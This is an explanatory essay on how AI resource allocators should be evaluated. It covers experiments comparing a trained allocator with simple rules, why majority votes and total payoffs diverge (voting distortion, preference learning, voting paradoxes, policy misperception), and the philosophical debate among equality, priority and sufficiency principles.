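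Experiment 4 addressed another concern, that people had too little experience with the allocators. Eighty groups each played three games in a row, half under the retrained AI and half under the proportional rule. Total payoffs rose from the first game to the third under the AI and fell under the proportional rule. The researchers had told the proportional groups that keeping 29% of each offer would sustain the pool, so ignorance of the right amount doesn't explain the decline. They had also told them that someone who keeps more than 29% may earn more than the others, which may have encouraged some players to keep more. The experiment didn't include the simple rule, so it is unknown whether that rule would stay popular after three games in which players kept earning more under the AI.

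### What the ratings can and can't show

The players never voted between the two allocators. Unlike in the 2022 study, separate groups tried and rated the AI and the simple rule. The researchers assigned allocators at random, so the gap in average ratings is good evidence that the simple rule, as presented, left people more satisfied, but it is much weaker evidence of which allocator they would choose. Someone who has kept 400 coins can't tell that another allocator might have let them keep 450, but they notice a confusing series of offers at once. Separate ratings may therefore give too much weight to clarity and too little to money.

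A more serious problem is that the two groups received different explanations. Players under the simple rule read that the allocator would tend to give to everyone when the pool was full and favour those who had returned the most when it was low. Players under the AI read only that it aimed to let "all players make the maximum amount of money possible", which would have been about as true of the simple rule.

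So it is not surprising that people found the simple rule easier to understand. The difference could also have affected the fairness ratings. A player who gets nothing for three rounds under the simple rule knows why and what would end the exclusion, but under the AI the same three rounds may look arbitrary. The explanations may even have changed how people played, and therefore the payoffs in Experiment 3.

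But the AI's behaviour could also explain the low ratings. The preprint shows that, unlike the simple rule, the AI sometimes excluded players who had just returned a sizeable amount. Many people would call that unfair even if it were explained well. Payoffs were also less equal under the AI, which may have lowered its ratings too.

Other research doesn't settle how much people value a good explanation. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people, who rated interpretability as more important when an AI's decisions involved high stakes and scarce resources. But respondents to the survey in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* ranked interpretability fourth of five qualities in a decision-maker, behind accuracy, impartiality and consistency and ahead of empathy.

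An experiment could separate fairness from understandability by pairing each allocator with two kinds of explanation. Some groups under each allocator would read only its goal. The others would read a description of its behaviour, for example, that the AI usually stops offers to players who return little, readmits them after a few rounds and divides more equally when the pool is full. If the simple rule still seemed fairer when both groups had read only the goal, the explanation couldn't be the cause. If describing the AI's behaviour closed the gap, the explanation would account for most of it.

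Explanations can change behaviour, so a further test should hold the offers fixed. Researchers could show new participants recordings of the same games, vary only the explanation, and ask how fair the allocator was. To find out which allocator people would choose, researchers should have each group play under both, in random order, and then vote.

Even this design assumes that fairness and understandability are separate. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that fair procedure requires explainability when AI allocates medical resources, although it accepts that opaque algorithms may sometimes be justifiable. On that view, an allocator that people can't understand is less fair for that reason, and players who marked the AI down were not mistaken.

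### Follow-ups in simulation

No independent team appears to have repeated these experiments with human players. All the participants came from the UK and the US, and the researchers collected no data on age, gender or other characteristics, so it is unclear who benefits most from such an allocator, even within those countries.

Later work on the payoff target has used simulated people. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a planner with the sum of everyone's payoffs in simulated problems of taxation, teamwork and choosing where to build a facility. The planner estimates each simulated person's hidden skills or preferences from their past behaviour, and it collected higher rewards than other learning methods. This is little evidence of whether real people would like the results.

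In the closest follow-up, *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) placed 50 simulated individuals on a network. Each individual has a pool that they share with their neighbours, and each tends to copy neighbours who earn more. Equal shares again led to collapse. Proportional shares kept only about half the population cooperating, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. A planner rewarded only for individuals' average resources brought cooperation close to 100% in runs of 200 steps, with a Gini of about 0.3 on networks with a few highly connected members. Oin and colleagues stress that such a reward doesn't guarantee low inequality, because the average can be high even when the gaps between individuals are large.

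This support for the 2025 findings is only partly independent, because the planner began training by imitating several existing rules, including a version of the simple rule with an exponent of 13. Training succeeded in seven of eight attempts when that rule was among those it imitated, but failed in all eight when it could imitate only equal and proportional shares.

On networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the planner divided resources mostly in proportion to contributions, but gave equal shares a weight of about 0.40 where local resources were scarcest. The 2025 rule, by contrast, is least equal when the pool is low. The two probably differ because individuals in the network game can't cooperate at all once their own resources fall below a minimum, and the group then loses their future contributions. How equally an allocator trained on payoffs divides resources, and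 when, therefore depends on what people need in order to contribute.

A simple rule also did well in the network game. Oin and colleagues reduced the planner's behaviour to a table that sets the weights on equal shares, proportional shares and leaving a pool with its owner, based on local resources and the owner's number of connections. In runs of 20,000 steps on new networks, cooperation fell and inequality rose under the neural planner on two of the four network types, while the simpler rule kept cooperation high on all four.

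## Why do votes and payoffs come apart?

In the five-person example, a majority preferred policy X although policy Y would have paid out 55% more in total. Players in the 2025 experiments also rated the less profitable of two allocators higher. Such gaps have at least four causes, only some of which are reasons to trust payoffs over votes. A vote doesn't show how much the voter stands to gain or lose, a majority may have no stable favourite, voters may misjudge how a rule will change behaviour, and some people vote for what they think is fair to others.

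### Votes don't show how much is at stake

Suppose 100 people vote between options A and B. Economists call what an option is worth to a person its utility, and here each person's utilities for A and B add up to 1. The choice hardly matters to 51 of the voters, for whom A is worth 0.51 and B 0.49. It matters much more to the other 49, for whom A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. A wins by 51 votes to 49, but its total utility is only 51 × 0.51 ≈ 26, while B's is 51 × 0.49 + 49 ≈ 74, or 2.8 times as much.

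The distortion of a voting rule is the largest possible ratio of the highest total utility that any option offers to the total under the option that the rule picks. For a majority vote between two options, with utilities scaled as above, the distortion is 3. If A wins among n voters, at least n/2 of them value A at 1/2 or more, so A's total is at least n/4. The totals for A and B add up to n, so B's total is at most 3n/4, three times A's minimum. The example would reach this limit if half the voters were exactly indifferent and A won on a tie-break.

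The bound depends heavily on the scaling, and amounts of money aren't scaled this way. If person 4 received 1,400 under Y in the five-person example, Y would pay out 71 times as much as X, the majority's choice.

More options also increase the distortion, even with scaled utilities. Under the Borda count, a voter's first choice among four options gets 3 points, the second 2 and the third 1. If half the voters rank the options A, B, D, C and the other half C, B, D, A, then B wins with an average of 2 points per voter, while A and C average 1.5. But if every voter values only their first choice, B is worth nothing to anyone, so the distortion is infinite.

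These results assume that people always vote for the option they prefer, however slight the preference. In practice, people sometimes vote for the option they like less, and they do so more often when they have little at stake. This can help, because vote shares then contain some information about how strong people's preferences are.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply this idea to language models, which companies train on people's choices between pairs of responses. In their model, a user's utility u for each response lies between 0 and 1, and the user chooses response x over response y with probability

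1 / (1 + e^(−β × (u(x) − u(y)))),

where β measures how reliably choices follow preferences. They prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses, even with unlimited users. If people choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

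The proof uses an example in which a small minority has a lot at stake. Suppose β has that value, 1% of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from every other response, and the remaining 99% get 0 from A and 0.0043 from every other response. The votes in every comparison then split 50–50, so they don't distinguish A from the other responses. Yet A's average utility is 0.01, compared with about 0.0043 for each of the others.

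Any further loss depends on the training method. The most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a single score to each response as if one typical user had made all the comparisons. When β is large, its distortion is at least about twice the unavoidable minimum. If the trained model has to stay close to the original, as is usual, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, trains the model toward a mix of responses that no other mix beats in an average comparison. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the minimum distortion in every case they consider.

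The simulated voters in the Democratic AI project followed the same kind of curve, so their votes also reflected how much each voter stood to gain. Whether real votes do too depends on why people are inconsistent. If they choose at random because they aren't paying attention, you can't tell much from a narrow result about how much anyone cares.

A system can also reduce distortion by giving different people different things. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single system that responds differently to different, possibly overlapping groups of users, and prove the same bound on distortion for each group. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. This works for coffee because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's,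 but an allocator dividing a fixed pool can give one group more only by giving another less.

### Can voters report intensity directly?

Quadratic voting lets people buy extra votes at a rising price. Buying v votes costs v² credits, so two votes cost 4 and ten cost 100. Suppose a voter would gain g if their side won and thinks each extra vote raises the chance of winning by p. If a credit is worth one unit of utility, buying v votes has an expected value of p × g × v − v², which is highest at v = p × g / 2. Voters with the same estimate of p therefore buy votes in proportion to what they stand to gain. In the example with 100 people, the 51 near-indifferent voters each have 0.02 at stake and the other 49 each have 1. For every 49 votes the minority buys, the majority buys 51 × 0.02 ≈ 1, so B wins.

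The argument is weaker outside the example. If credits cost money, a rich voter gives up less by spending them, which is a serious flaw when the vote is about how to divide money. If everyone gets the same number of free credits, voters need other decisions to spend them on. Their votes then show which decisions matter most to each of them, but not whether a decision matters more to one person than to another. Groups can also cheat. One person needs 10,000 credits to cast 100 votes, but ten people who agree to cast ten votes each need only 1,000 credits in total.

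There is little evidence on how quadratic voting performs in decisions about AI. In *Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2025), 114 US internet users voted on how a language model should interpret political videos. Quadratic voting gave participants a stronger sense of political equality than weighted voting did, but their view of the process doesn't show whether the result served them better.

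Asking voters to score each option from 0 to 100 is simpler, but someone who mildly prefers A has an incentive to give A 100 and B 0. None of these methods is necessary when the system already records the stakes, as in the DeepMind games, where the allocator knew exactly how many coins each player received. Asking people how strongly they prefer an option is more useful when the stakes are hidden, such as when one applicant needs a grant for medicine and another would spend the same sum on a holiday.

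### A fixed sum may have no majority winner

Three people have to divide 100 coins by majority vote, and each votes for whichever division gives them more.

| Division | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| C | 0 | 45 | 55 |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer B to A, persons 2 and 3 prefer C to B, and persons 1 and 2 prefer A to C. Each division loses to another by two votes to one, so there is no majority favourite for an allocator to choose. The payoff target doesn't favour any division either, because every division pays out 100.

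A majority would also vote to replace any other division, even an equal split. If the coins of someone who has some are divided between the other two people, both of them are better off, so they outvote the person who loses.

If coins can be lost in redistribution, a series of majority votes can leave everyone worse off. For example, three people might start with (30, 30, 40) coins. Persons 1 and 2 would vote to replace this with (35, 35, 0). Persons 2 and 3 would then vote for (0, 36, 10), and persons 1 and 3 for (1, 0, 11). After these three votes, only 12 of the 100 coins remain, and each person has less than at the start. Voters who compare only the two options in front of them would approve each change, though voters who looked ahead might reject the first.

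When majority preferences among three divisions form a cycle, whoever sets the order of voting can decide the result, because the division that enters last always wins. If A faces B first, B wins and then loses to C. If B faces C first, C wins and then loses to A.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. Arrow considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group, and set four conditions:

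- The rule produces a consistent ranking whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's preferences always decide the result.

No rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails the first, because it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. The theorem does not apply to adding up payoffs, but only because that method uses the sizes of gains and losses as well as rankings. It also treats a coin as worth the same to everyone, which is often false.

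Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a related theorem in the 1970s. If a rule picks one winner from people's rankings and at least three options can win, then either one person dictates the result or a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking. For example, if A faces B and the winner faces C, honest voting on the three divisions leads to C, and person 1 gets nothing. If person 1 instead votes for A in the first round, despite preferring B, A wins both rounds and person 1 gets 50 coins.

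Some rules limit what a dishonest voter can gain. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) studies how to split a budget among projects when each voter approves of some of them. A voter's utility is the share of the budget that goes to projects they approve of. Earlier work showed that no rule for this task can be efficient, give every voter something and never reward a lie. Aziz and colleagues prove that under the Nash product rule, which maximises the product of everyone's utilities, a lie can at most double a voter's utility. The rule is also reasonably fair to minorities. If three voters approve only of a library and two only of a park, it gives the library 60% and the park 40%, whereas maximising the sum of utilities would give the library everything.

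Rules that aim to help the worst-off can be easier to exploit. In a simplified version of an example from Aziz and colleagues, one voter approves only of a library, another of a park and a pool, and a third only of the pool. A rule that raises the lowest utility as far as possible gives half the budget to the library and half to the pool. If the second voter claims to like only the park, the rule gives each project a third, and that voter's true utility rises from one half to two-thirds. So people can also manipulate a distributive target if it relies on what they report.

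Cycles are less likely when the options lie along a line. Suppose an election is only about how much weight to give equal shares, and everyone likes a weight less the further it is from their own favourite. The median voter's favourite then beats every other weight. DeepMind's original family of rules had two adjustable numbers, which is enough to make cycles possible. The elections with real people had only two options each, so neither theorem applied.

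Nash learning deals with a cycle by picking at random. If A, B and C were the only options, it would choose each with probability one third. The three people would receive 36.7, 31.7 and 31.7 coins on average, but whichever option it picked, one of them would get nothing.

### Voters misjudge how a rule will change behaviour

People can vote for a lower payoff by mistake when they wrongly predict how others will behave. *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2018) tested this with 768 students at UC Berkeley and Brown University. The students played in pairs and chose whether to cooperate or defect. One version of the game was a prisoner's dilemma, and the other added a tax of 1 point on cooperating and 4 on defecting.

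| Choices | Your payoff without the tax | Your payoff with the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 | 8 |
| You cooperate, partner defects | 3 | 2 |
| You defect, partner cooperates | 11 | 7 |
| Both defect | 5 | 1 |

The tax lowers every payoff in the table, but two selfish players end up with 8 points each instead of 5. Without the tax, a player earns 2 points more by defecting, whatever the partner does, so both defect. The tax makes cooperating earn 1 point more in either case, so both cooperate.

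Most participants played five rounds without the tax, then voted on whether to play five more with or without it. In some sessions the majority decided, and in others the computer picked one member's vote at random. After the votes, people playing with the tax cooperated 96% of the time and earned an average of 7.74 points, compared with 23% and 5.90 points for those playing without it. Yet 53.6% of them had voted for the game without the tax.

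Voters' expectations explain much of this. Suppose someone expects partners to cooperate with probability p without the tax and q with it. Defecting without the tax earns 5 + 6p on average, and cooperating with the tax earns 2 + 6q, so they expect to earn more with the tax if q exceeds p by more than 50 percentage points. In control groups where the computer chose the game at random, cooperation was 76 points higher with the tax. Voters who, like these groups, had started without the tax expected a difference of only 35 points on average.

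To test whether these beliefs caused the votes, Dal Bó and colleagues ran another experiment with 192 students, who played against a computer that copied earlier participants' behaviour. The researchers fixed the students' own moves in advance. They showed half the students earlier groups in which cooperation was 50% in both games, and 76% of these students voted against the tax. The other half saw groups in which cooperation was 17% without the tax and 83% with it, and about 42% of them voted against it. Concern for others can't explain these votes, since nobody else's payoff was at stake. Half the students also voted to abolish the tax in a version of the original experiment that started with it, so attachment to the familiar isn't the main cause either.

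Experience removed much of the error. In groups that voted before every round, support for the untaxed game fell from 51% to 28% over five votes. But nearly three-quarters of those who still supported it at the end had already played the taxed game, and most of them had seen enough cooperation there to make the taxed game the better choice.

This matters for how an AI allocator collects votes. DeepMind's players voted after trying both rules, so they had less need to guess how others would behave.

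Nunnari, Proto and Rustichini (2025), in *Cognitive Abilities and the Demand for Bad Policy*, held a similar vote with a representative UK sample instead of students, and the reform was again unpopular. Its support came mainly from people who scored high on cognitive tests and had confidence in other people's abilities. By varying what participants learned about others' test scores, the researchers showed that this confidence affected the votes. So a voter may understand the tax perfectly and still reject it because they doubt that others do, which isn't a mistake if the doubt is justified.

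Voters can also reject a reform that would raise the total payoff even when their beliefs are accurate, as Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in 1991. Suppose 40 of 100 voters know they will each gain 10 from a reform. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 10 and 40 will lose 6, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of these 60 expects to lose 0.67 on average, so they vote against the reform and it fails. It would have raised the total by 360, and 60 of the 100 voters would have been glad of it afterwards.

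Designers can sometimes avoid the error by changing the rule. In *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026) repeated the vote on the tax in Valencia, and 72.5% of participants rejected it. Other participants voted on a different reform, which takes 8 points from anyone who defects while their partner cooperates and gives them to the partner. A lone cooperator then earns 11 and a lone defector 3, so the reform appeals even to people who expect others to keep defecting. Only 30% of these participants rejected it. Ghidoni and colleagues compare the reform to the priority that some countries give registered organ donors, which is worth most when few others register.

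Part of the improvement may simply have come from the new reform having no tax, which raised the payoff for mutual cooperation from 8 to 9. When the researchers kept the tax and added a transfer of 5 points, 58.3% still voted against the reform.

### Some people vote for a fair result

Someone who votes for a lower payoff may also care about other things. Suppose five people have incomes of 20, 20, 10, 2 and 2 and vote on a tax that would leave them with 12, 12, 9, 9 and 9. The tax would reduce their total income from 54 to 51. If everyone votes for the option that gives them the higher income, the tax fails by three votes to two.

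A small concern for equality can reverse this result. In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula that starts with a person's own payoff, then subtracts the average amount by which others are ahead, multiplied by a, and the average amount by which others are behind, multiplied by b. Each average includes all the other people, even those with a gap of zero. For the person in the middle, the present incomes are worth 10 − 5a − 4b and the taxed incomes are worth 9 − 1.5a. That person votes for the tax if 3.5a + 4b is more than 1, which is true when a and b are both 0.15. The tax then passes, and the group loses 3 units without anyone making an error.

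In *A little fairness may induce a lot of redistribution in democracy* (2006), Jean-Robert Tyran and Rupert Sausgruber tested this idea with laboratory votes on redistribution. A model that included such a concern for equality predicted the outcomes far better than one based on pure self-interest.

A strong enough concern for equality can also prevent cycles. When three people divide 100 coins and vote by Fehr and Schmidt's formula, an equal split beats every other division if b is above 2/3 for at least two of them. Someone with a b that high would rather keep an equal share than join a majority that takes coins from the third person.

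Votes may exaggerate what people would give up for others, because a single vote rarely decides a large election. If the fair option would cost a voter 100 coins and their vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the result, voting for it costs them a tenth of a coin on average. *Moral Bias in Large Elections* (Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni, 2009) argues that this makes large electorates more likely to choose the option that voters consider morally better, and reports experimental evidence consistent with that.

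DeepMind's elections mostly avoided this problem because every vote affected the odds. That may be one reason self-interest explained those votes so well.

### When to trust the votes

A vote based on a false belief about how people behave is poor evidence of what the voter wants. In that case, the payoffs people actually earn under each rule are a better guide, and voters would presumably want to know them.

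Votes also don't record how strongly people care about the outcome, but this is a reason to prefer total payoff as the target only where payoffs measure what is at stake for each person. For example, a rule might take 2 coins from each of 51 rich people and give 1 coin to each of 49 hungry people. A self-interested majority would reject this rule, and so would an allocator that maximises total payoff, because the group loses 53 coins, even though the rule could easily raise total welfare.

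Cycles in majority voting show that "what the majority wants" is sometimes undefined. They don't support aiming for the highest total payoff instead, because every way of dividing a fixed sum has the same total.

When people vote out of concern for others, their votes are evidence that payoffs don't fully measure what they value. An allocator that overrides those votes to raise the total payoff isn't correcting a mistake, although the voters' idea of fairness may still be wrong.

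One election can mix several of these motives. To separate mistakes from preferences, a designer could show people what everyone earned under each rule and let them vote again. If they then switch to the rule with the higher total, they had probably misjudged it. If they still vote against it, the designer could offer the same choice to outsiders, who have no payoffs at stake. Outsiders who also chose the lower total would have a reason other than self-interest.

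## What do equality, priority and sufficiency ask for?

Outsiders who vote for a lower total because it seems fairer may dislike gaps between people, want to help whoever is worst off, or want everyone to have enough. A transfer from rich to poor usually serves all three aims, so people rarely have to say which one they favor. But an allocator needs a definite rule, and rules based on these aims can conflict.

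Suppose an allocator can measure three people's welfare on a common scale, where 10 is enough for a decent life. It has to choose one of five options.

| Option | Welfare levels | Total | Largest gap | Lowest | Sum of square roots | People with at least 10 | Total shortfall below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 81 | 82 | 81 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 4, 9, 49 | 62 | 45 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 7 |
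| 3 | 9, 9, 16 | 34 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1, 16, 16 | 33 | 15 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 18 |

An allocator that maximises total welfare picks option 1. Each of the others wins under some principle of distribution:

- Egalitarianism is the view that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. An allocator that cares about nothing else picks the smallest gap, option 5.
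- Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The allocator converts each person's welfare w into a score g(w) that rises more and more slowly, then maximises the sum of the scores. If g is the square root, it picks option 2.
- Maximin is the rule that picks the option whose worst-off person is best off, here option 3.
- Sufficientarianism is the view that what matters most is that everyone has enough. An allocator that counts the people who reach 10 picks option 4, while one that minimises the total shortfall picks option 3.

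The rules also need different data. Counting needs only a yes or no for each person, and maximin needs only a comparison of the worst-off. The prioritarian rule needs each person's exact level but can score people one at a time, whereas the egalitarian rule has to compare each person with everyone else.

### Equality and levelling down

The case for equality as a goal in itself starts from fairness. In an example from *Illuminating Egalitarianism* (2014), a child who gets one piece of candy while another gets two will immediately call it unfair. The philosopher Larry Temkin claims more generally, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, that it is unfair, and therefore bad, for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own.

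People also object to inequality because of its effects. Otsuka and Voorhoeve's *Equality versus Priority* mentions stigma, servility among the worst off, and elites' control of the media. To separate inequality from its effects, Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) imagines a world whose two halves don't know about each other. In one version, half the people are at a welfare level of 100 and half at 200. In the other, everyone is at 140. The first version has the higher average, and its inequality can't cause envy or domination. Anyone who still thinks the first version is worse because it is unequal believes inequality is bad in itself.

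Other egalitarians believe only that people ought to divide things equally. Suppose we are about to hand out equal shares when a gust of wind scatters them unequally. We have a reason to redistribute if the gap itself is bad, but we may have none if we wanted equal shares only to avoid favouritism, because nobody chose the unequal shares. An allocator that only has to avoid favouritism can split a grant equally and ignore what people already own. One that has to reduce gaps however they arose must know everyone's starting position and compensate for the differences.

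Parfit's levelling-down objection is aimed at the claim that inequality is bad in itself:

1. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it is always an improvement in at least one respect.
2. It is possible to remove inequality by harming the better-off and helping nobody. In a world where half the people are blind, someone could blind the rest.
3. Blinding them would not be an improvement in any respect.
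4. So inequality is not bad in itself.

The usual first response is that blinding people would be much worse overall, since equality isn't the only thing that matters. That is true, but it doesn't refute the third premise. It does show that egalitarians can avoid terrible policies, and Parfit argues that they can do so without making their view trivial.

Parfit describes "Moderate" egalitarians, who think that half the people at 100 and half at 200 is better than everyone at 100, since nobody loses. They may also think that half at 70 and half at 200 is worse than everyone at 100, although the average is 135. An allocator reaches both judgements if it scores each outcome as average welfare minus λ times the gap between the better-off half and the worse-off half, with λ between about 0.27 and 0.5. With λ at 0.4, the equal outcome scores 100 and the others score 110 and 83. As long as λ stays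 below 0.5, the score falls whenever somebody loses and nobody gains, so this allocator never levels down.

Temkin rejects the third premise and accepts that a world where everyone is blind would be better in one respect. Temkin thinks the premise seems obvious because people assume the Slogan, which is Temkin's name for the claim that an outcome can't be better or worse in any way unless it is better or worse for someone. To test the Slogan, Temkin imagines an afterlife in which mass murderers fare better than saints, and the saints would fare no better if the murderers got what they deserved. The murderers' good fortune is worse for nobody, but most people would think it worse in terms of justice.

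The philosopher John Broome replied that the injustice is bad for the saints. Temkin then removed the saints from the example. If there are only murderers and they all live very well, the injustice harms nobody. Broome sees no injustice in that case, because he thinks desert only determines how people should fare relative to one another. But most people who believe in deserved punishment don't think it depends on whether saints exist.

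Parfit (2012) later defends the objection in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, arguing that it never depended on the Slogan. Someone can believe that deserved punishment is good even if it benefits nobody, and still see nothing good in universal blindness. Temkin had already replied to people in this position that "an insistent denial hardly constitutes an argument". The two sides seem to be left with different intuitions, and Parfit himself calls the objection forceful but not decisive.

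A designer doesn't have to resolve this philosophical argument. An allocator whose only goal is a small gap will level down whenever that is the easiest way to achieve it. In the table it picks option 5, although everyone would have at least 9 under option 3. Both sides would want the objective to give welfare enough weight to rule out that choice.

### Priority and risk

Parfit states the alternative as "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." This is a claim about people's absolute levels. Parfit compares it to the way people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. In the same way, a benefit to a badly off person would matter just as much if nobody were better off. Prioritarians therefore see no good at all in levelling down.

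Money does more for the poor than for the rich, so someone who cares only about total welfare can favor giving it to the poor. Prioritarians add that the same amount of welfare also counts for more when it goes to someone who has less welfare.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve illustrate the difference with a version of a case by Thomas Nagel. A parent has two children, Ann, who is healthy, and Ben, who will soon become disabled. In the city, which has better treatment for Ben, Ann's welfare would be 60 and Ben's 39. In the suburbs, Ann's would be 70 and Ben's 30. The suburbs have the higher total, 100 against 99. But a prioritarian who adds up the square roots of the children's welfare gets 13.99 for the city and 13.84 for the suburbs, and so chooses the city.

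Maximin is the extreme form of priority. Under maximin, the city is the right choice even if the suburbs would raise Ann's welfare to 1,000. John Rawls's "difference principle" is the best-known version, although Rawls applied it to the basic institutions of a society and only alongside equal liberty and equal opportunity. Maximin also differs from equality. Suppose two people could both be at 5, or one could be at 5 and the other at 8. An egalitarian may prefer the first outcome, while plain maximin ranks the two equally. A refinement called leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off person, ranks the second higher. Parfit found support for all three answers in Rawls's text and concluded that Rawls's real view was the last, that the unequal outcome is better.

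The main objection to priority comes from *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (Otsuka and Voorhoeve, 2009). Suppose the parent has only one child, Cathy, who has a 50% chance of becoming disabled. With the same numbers as before, Cathy's welfare would be 60 or 39 in the city and 70 or 30 in the suburbs, so her expected welfare is 49.5 in the city and 50 in the suburbs. Each prioritarian sum is half what it was for Ann and Ben, so the city's is still higher. A parent who followed priority would therefore choose the city, against Cathy's expected interests, even though the choice affects nobody else.

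Caution can't explain this choice, because the welfare numbers already include any reasonable aversion to risk. Otsuka and Voorhoeve define the scale by the gambles that a rational person would accept for Cathy's sake. Their deeper complaint is that prioritarians treat Cathy's two possible futures like two separate people. If the parent chooses the suburbs and Cathy becomes disabled, the parent can tell her that it was the best bet for her. A parent couldn't justify the move to Ben in this way, because he never stood to gain from it. They add that, in most studies, people give more weight to the worst-off when a choice involves different people than when it involves one person's possible futures.

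Parfit replies with a case that falls between these two. Suppose exactly one of two children will become disabled, but the parent doesn't know which. Each child faces the same gamble as Cathy, and the suburbs are the better bet for both. Otsuka and Voorhoeve still think the parent should choose the city, to help whichever child turns out worse off. Parfit asks why that child could justifiably complain about the suburbs if Cathy, who faced the same gamble, could not. Otsuka and Voorhoeve answer that the disabled child's claim, unlike Cathy's, competes with the claim of a better-off sibling.

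Another reply, from Porter's *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012), is that even if prioritarians overlook the unity of a single life, that may not count against a principle for dividing things among different people.

This second reply seems right for most allocators. In a large population with independent risks, some people will almost certainly end up worse off than others, and both sides agree that those people should get extra weight. The dispute matters more when everyone will do well or badly together, as when a fishery may collapse. A prioritarian allocator would then give up some expected welfare to make the collapse less severe, while Otsuka and Voorhoeve's argument supports choosing the option with the best prospects.

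Some prioritarians avoid the problem by applying the extra weight to people's expected welfare instead of their final welfare. The choice affects how an allocator should handle things it can't divide. If two equally sick patients need one organ, weighting expected welfare makes a lottery better than simply giving it to one of them. Weighting final welfare makes the two equally good, because one patient goes without either way. But weighting expected welfare also makes the suburbs the better choice in the case with two children, even though they are worse for whichever child becomes disabled.

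### How much is enough?

In "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987), Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters about money is whether people have enough, not whether some have more than others. He gave the example of ten people who each need 5 units of a resource to survive when only 40 units are available. If the units are split equally, each person gets 4 and all ten die, whereas giving 5 units each to eight people saves those eight.

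The example also shows that "aim for sufficiency" is not specific enough to be a rule. An allocator that maximised the number of people with enough would choose the unequal division, because eight people have enough under it and nobody does under the equal one. But the total shortfall is 10 units under both, since the equal division leaves ten people 1 unit short and the unequal one leaves two people 5 units short. An allocator that minimised total shortfall would therefore have no reason to prefer saving eight people to letting all ten die.

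In other cases, counting the people who reach the threshold gives the worse answer. Suppose 10 is a poverty line, and a programme can either raise three people from 9 to 10 or raise one person from 0 to 8. Counting favours the first option because it brings three people to the line. Minimising total shortfall favours the second, which removes 8 units of poverty instead of 3. If life at 9 is much like life at 10, the second option is clearly better. Counting makes sense when the threshold marks a sudden change, such as survival, but otherwise it gives an allocator a reason to neglect the poorest.

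Total shortfall still treats a unit as equally valuable to someone at 0 and someone at 9. The economists James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke proposed a family of poverty measures in 1984 that can fix this by squaring each shortfall before adding them up. In the example, the first option then reduces poverty by 3 and the second by 96. (With Frankfurt's 40 units, squaring would favour the equal split that kills everyone.)

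The threshold is harder to set. Frankfurt defines "enough" as the amount with which a person could reasonably be content, and *Is Harry Frankfurt’s ‘Doctrine of Sufficiency’ Sufficient?* points out that this may vary with people's aims and circumstances. An allocator would then have to know what each person was trying to do with their life.

In 2007 Paula Casal separated two claims that sufficientarians often make together. Farrelly (2007) explains in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* that the positive thesis is that it is important for people to live above some threshold, and the negative thesis is that certain further distributive requirements don't matter. The negative thesis creates a dilemma about where to set the threshold. If it is low, the gap between billionaires and people who can barely meet their basic needs doesn't matter. If it is high, most people fall below it, and we still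 need to know which of them to help first.

In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, Roger Crisp sets the threshold at the level where an impartial observer would stop feeling compassion. Benefits to people below it matter more the worse off those people are, and non-trivial benefits to them take absolute priority over anything that happens to people above it. Nobody above the threshold has priority over anyone else above it. To support this last claim, Crisp imagines choosing between giving fine wine to a few rich people and giving it to many even richer ones. It seems absurd to favour the first group for being slightly less rich. The example is less convincing if we replace the wine with something important, such as ten more years of life.

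Knight's *Enough Is Too Much* argues that absolute priority is excessive, partly because it applies however large the benefits are and however many people receive them. A modest gain for one person just below the line would outweigh enormous gains for a million people just above it. Absolute priority also makes measurement errors serious. South Africa's automated check could mistake a loan for income, and an applicant pushed over the line by this mistake lost the whole grant.

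Liam Shields has proposed a gentler version, in which our reasons to benefit people persist above the threshold, but the rate at which they weaken as people become better off changes suddenly there. For example, the weight of an extra unit might fall steadily from 10 at level 0 to 1 at level 10, and stay at 1 from there on. An allocator with this rule would act like a prioritarian below the threshold and maximise total welfare above it. Because the weight doesn't jump at the threshold, small errors do less damage.

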